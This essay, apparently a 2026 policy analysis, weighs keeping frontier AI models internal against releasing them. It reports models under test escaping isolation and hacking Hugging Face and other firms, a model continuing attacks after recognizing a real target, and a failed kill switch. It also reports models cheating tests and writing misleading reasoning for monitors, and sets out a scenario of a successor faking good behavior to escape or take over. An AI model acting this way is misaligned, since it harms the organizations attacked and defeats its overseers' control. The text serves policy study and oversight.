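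The best argument against holding back biology models for defense is that defenders mostly lack things a model can't supply, such as factories, trial volunteers, stockpiles and money. OpenAI concedes in its plan that "Biology is physical". This argument is convincing for the response to an attack, where GPT-Rosalind's few extra points on a research test would make little difference. It is weaker for preparation, where better designs could eventually save lives. Those designs would justify giving vetted users access to a model that answers more questions, but they don't require a company to keep its strongest model from the public forever.

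Restriction also works better against some attackers than others. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defense. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state with its own scientists can mostly get around these limits, so other countries have to deter it.

### Do released models help novices?

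The best experiment so far found little effect, but it tested models from mid-2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The filters that normally block dangerous biology answers were off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that imitated the steps of producing a virus.

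Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, but the true effect could have been anything from slightly lowering the chance of success to slightly more than doubling it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

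In November, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that some novices failed because their plans could not have worked. Many people had instead taken the original result as evidence that novices fail for lack of hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't teach. In one task, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have passed the planning stage, but only 29 used a plan that could have worked. The others often went wrong because the models had given them bad advice. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate was 41 percent among those with a workable plan, compared with 21 percent among all 56.

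Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial would likely show a larger effect. However, the 41 percent may partly reflect that people who planned well were also better in the laboratory. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. They base this judgment on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a new trial.

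AI already helped novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The advantage disappeared in one test where everyone received the key paper, which suggests that part of the benefit came from finding the right information.

Today's best models outscore experts on difficult virology questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on one set, compared with about 22 percent for experts. Such scores are weak evidence of whether a novice could carry out the work, and they exclude questions the model refused. Released models with good safeguards may therefore give an attacker much less help than these figures suggest. But a model's refusals can change after launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes the same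 model responding differently to the same questions on different days, so a safeguard that passed its tests at launch needs regular retesting.

### Greenblatt's case for tolerating open-weight release

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written in mid-2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considered whether companies should release open-weight models once the models could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that releasing them would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than offering equally capable models only as services with good safeguards.

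The figure of 100,000 deaths a year is an expected value, and most years would be far less deadly. Greenblatt put the deaths from Covid at about 30 million and thought that open-weight release would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of even deadlier pandemics. He called the estimate very uncertain, especially because nobody knows how many reasonably competent people would try to cause a pandemic.

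Greenblatt still thought release would probably do more good than harm, because he was more worried about AI systems escaping human control and taking over, which he considered roughly 30 percent likely. Open-weight models let researchers outside the companies study and modify AI systems freely, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He expected both effects to reduce the risk of a takeover.

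If a takeover killed everyone, reducing its probability by one in 80,000 would save about 100,000 expected lives. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore depends less on his estimate of deaths from biological weapons than on whether open-weight models reduce the risk of a takeover at all. He acknowledged that the models could also increase this risk by helping more people develop stronger AI. One commenter objected that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open-weight models then available. If that is still true, open-weight models may reduce the risk too little to justify the deaths.

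Greenblatt did not campaign for open-weight release, which he described as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also advised people worried mainly about an AI takeover not to campaign against release. He expected to oppose it once models could greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons. His case for release would also be weaker if safety researchers had better access to companies' closed models, because they would need open-weight models less.

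He recommended several protections whether or not companies release the weights. Removing dangerous virology data before training might cut the risk from an open-weight model to a half or a third, though users could later train the model on that data. He thought that much better screening of DNA orders, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs with known threats. Screening would not be enough once models can help design new threats.

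## The July 2026 escapes and the debate over internal-only models

Withholding a model keeps criminals from using it, but the company still has to train and test it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing had reached the internet and broken into other organizations' systems. Some of these models were not available to the public.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

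OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never meant to release. Many copies were working on the test at once. Some got stuck, found a way onto the internet and searched for the answers, which they expected to find among the datasets on Hugging Face. No one had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

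The break-in began on July 11. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the copies ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, put private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. At the end of July, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) noted that OpenAI had found more affected organizations and services than it first reported.

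Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its security software, which uses AI to sort warning signs from routine activity, flagged the intrusion. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but that it didn't know which model was responsible. It had found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

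OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network on July 19, eight days after the break-in began. It linked this activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on July 21. One of its teams had seen a model get forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how serious this was. OpenAI concedes that it should have acted sooner on some early signals.

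Linch writes in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that anyone found out partly by luck, because Hugging Face went public and OpenAI probably felt forced to follow. OpenAI's alarm suggests that it would have discovered the activity in its own network anyway, but without Hugging Face's announcement it might have taken longer to learn what the models had done elsewhere.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Its investigation found that the models under test had much weaker protection than the ones it sells. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The company's monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover the original test. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted its security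 team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. Companies deliberately weaken safeguards in such tests to learn what a model can do, so a withheld model may be more dangerous during testing than a released model is when customers use it.

### Anthropic's three cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations, the earliest in April. Anthropic published these findings on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

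| Model | Who could use it by July | What it did | When the target seemed to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The public | Took credentials from one company and reached several hundred rows of its data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted defenders | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
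| A research model | Anthropic's staff | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-in. These attacks might never have been discovered if Anthropic had not reviewed its records.

Anthropic described its cases as quite different from OpenAI's. OpenAI's models had broken out of isolation, while Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left Claude with internet access by mistake and told it that it had none. Anthropic blamed its testing arrangements more than the models, and was somewhat reassured that the newest model decided to stop. The distinction is fair with regard to the cause, but it made no difference to the organizations whose systems Claude entered. Opus 4.7 also kept attacking after it had recognized that the company it was attacking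 was real. Three cases are too few to show that newer models behave better, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Meta reported a similar incident within weeks. The damage in all these cases seems to have been limited, partly because the models were only trying to pass a test. But defenders value a reserve model for the same abilities, and they also need it to attack a system when asked. Anthropic blocked none of its partners' hacking tasks in Glasswing, so a partner that lets the model work unsupervised has to contain it too.

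### OpenAI's pauses and its November rules

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

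OpenAI began to monitor all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools. It estimated that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Staff are supposed to pause that work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

Anthropic did not follow with its own pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require one. This was not very reassuring, because less than three weeks earlier Anthropic had reported its own incidents, in which the models ran without the usual safeguards.

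OpenAI's new measures soon failed. On September 20 an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. Its shutdown mechanism also failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reported. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1. During this second pause it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

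The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document why a frontier training run is safe before they continue it. The proposal is based on the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

On November 18, OpenAI published rules for three stages in a model's life, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* calls research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. In the research stage, OpenAI trains models without a connection to the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, and the model's output must end within 35 seconds of an order to halt,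 according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In the second stage, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and watches it closely while staff use it. The third stage covers protection against misuse by customers.

A model that OpenAI keeps for its own staff would never reach the third stage, so its safety depends on the first two. Fast shutdown would have helped in July only after someone noticed the problem, which took OpenAI eight days. The automatic stop is therefore the more important change, though it too depends on monitoring that a capable model may learn to avoid.

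### Laws written for released models

The European Commission asked both companies for more information in October, including whether the break-ins had affected organizations in the EU. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

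The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. If the research exemption applies to these models, a company would face fewer obligations for a dangerous model it uses only internally than for a safer one it sells.

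Two bills in the US Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend even the "internal use" of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their models. TechSpot's account of September 20 suggests that this requirement would have a practical effect.

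### Keep, share or stop

By November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sold. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. They described two causes. Reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, so it can also teach them to cheat. The strongest models also increasingly reach conclusions without writing out their reasoning, or write a misleading version that satisfies the people and programs checking it.

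Employees and researchers were discussing three responses. A company could keep its strongest models internal, which would prevent customers from misusing them but do nothing about escapes. It could also offer narrow outside access through products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians. This would resemble the vetted programs for defenders, but it would be meant to limit what the model itself can do as well as what users can do with it. The third option was to stop training new models.

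Stopping is the only one of these options that avoids creating a model nobody can control, but a company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals. More than a thousand employees of AI companies acknowledged this problem in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Companies would still have to contain the models they already have.

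Neither company told Mills which of these it would choose. OpenAI's spokesperson said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson rejected the idea that keeping a model internal makes it safe, and said the company's responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves". Anthropic had already delayed the training of one model to improve security, and said it might slow down or hold back again even at a cost. Some employees doubted these assurances and feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

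### What outsiders lose

Outsiders find problems that a company misses. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, and they could not have done so if Anthropic had kept the model to itself. Linch wants independent auditors to watch every internal deployment, and wants logs and incident reports to be mandatory.

OpenAI has allowed some outside scrutiny of its models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the models' behavior in the July incident and published their own report. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. These specialists may find problems that ordinary users never would, but four organizations might still miss failures that some of a released model's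 millions of users would stumble on.

Internal-only use also means fewer people can use the model for defense. Anthropic's staff can scan open-source software, but they can't search Microsoft's private code or a bank's internal programs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says we are in a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage, and urges companies and governments to get advanced models to defenders. OpenAI sells such models, so the advice suits its business. Still, a company that kept its best model entirely to itself would waste much of that opportunity.

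Another objection is that holding back the strongest models concentrates power. The few companies that can use them gain an advantage in science, business and politics, and governments may not understand what the models can do. Publishing results helps a little. When an unreleased Claude model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, everyone could see that Anthropic had something better than its public models. But other people can't use a proof to test how the model behaves or to do their own work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written by the company's leaders in November, lists competition as one protection against concentrated power.

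The gap can also widen because a company can use its withheld model to build the next one. Suppose a model lets researchers do a year's work in six months, and the company keeps it internal for those six months. By the time the public gets the model, the company is a year of ordinary progress ahead, instead of the six months it would have been without the faster research. The longer lead over attackers would be useful for a permanent reserve, but the people who check each new model would have half as much time for the same amount of progress.

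### The argument for releasing sooner

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay published in the summer of 2026 before the July disclosures, makes the most detailed case against a large gap between internal and public models. It is mainly about an AI takeover, in which AI systems, or a few people who control them, seize power.

In the essay's scenario, a company uses a new model internally to automate AI research. The model helps build a more capable successor, which the company eventually releases. If the successor can take over and is inclined to, the catastrophe comes after release. But according to the essay, testing the successor and holding it back until it passes would be too late, because its goals depend on the model that built it. If that model had bad goals, the successor may have them too, and may be capable enough to fake good behavior in the tests, influence the release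 decision or escape. Competition would also push the company toward release.

The essay concludes that a company shouldn't delay public release unless it also slows down development and internal use. It suggests that companies release models that can automate most AI research before using them for that research. Giving access only to selected partners, as in Glasswing, would miss most of the benefits of public release, which include wider public understanding of AI and better tools for safety research.

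The July incidents support the essay's concern about internal use, and even suggest that the essay understates the danger, since the harm came before any release. But they don't show that earlier release would have helped. A responsible company has to test a model before releasing it, and the models escaped during tests. If OpenAI had released its research model quickly, Hugging Face could still have suffered the same attack, and criminals would have had the model too.

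Releasing a model could indirectly make internal use safer, because a company has to build safeguards when it prepares a model for customers. OpenAI's public safeguards would have greatly reduced the danger in July. But a company can monitor and contain its internal models without selling them, as OpenAI began to do in August. This argument for release depends on whether companies would do so without customers or regulators demanding it.

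The essay's argument about the speed of AI research partly weakens its case for release. Withholding a model doesn't slow the company that built it, but releasing it lets competitors use it for their own research or train on its answers. The essay concedes that this may be the biggest drawback of release. Withholding leaves fewer developers moving fast, while release spreads power more widely and probably speeds up the whole field. Which is worse depends on whether one fears concentrated power or rapid progress more, and the essay tentatively concludes that the benefits of release are greater.

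The essay also concedes to supporters of a reserve that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the near term, and that the best protection might be to keep the gap large so that defenders have as big an advantage as possible. It objects that this would take great discipline, cost a lot of money and be fragile. If a much stronger model suddenly became public, people who had not seen the steps in between would be less prepared for it. Another developer could cause such a jump by releasing an equal model, whatever the first company does.

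The essay's own example is less convincing. It argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because such a model posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. Anthropic's staff had been using a first version since February 24, so the public waited 105 days for Fable 5. The essay may well be right about catastrophe, but a model that doesn't threaten civilization can still help criminals shut down hospitals. Software makers used those weeks to fix flaws that attackers would have found with the same model.

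That delay also doesn't meet the essay's main condition, because Anthropic's staff kept using the model while the public waited. OpenAI came closer in September, when it both stopped training its most capable models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the essay, delaying release can be a step toward slowing internal work, and people who support delays for that reason should say so.
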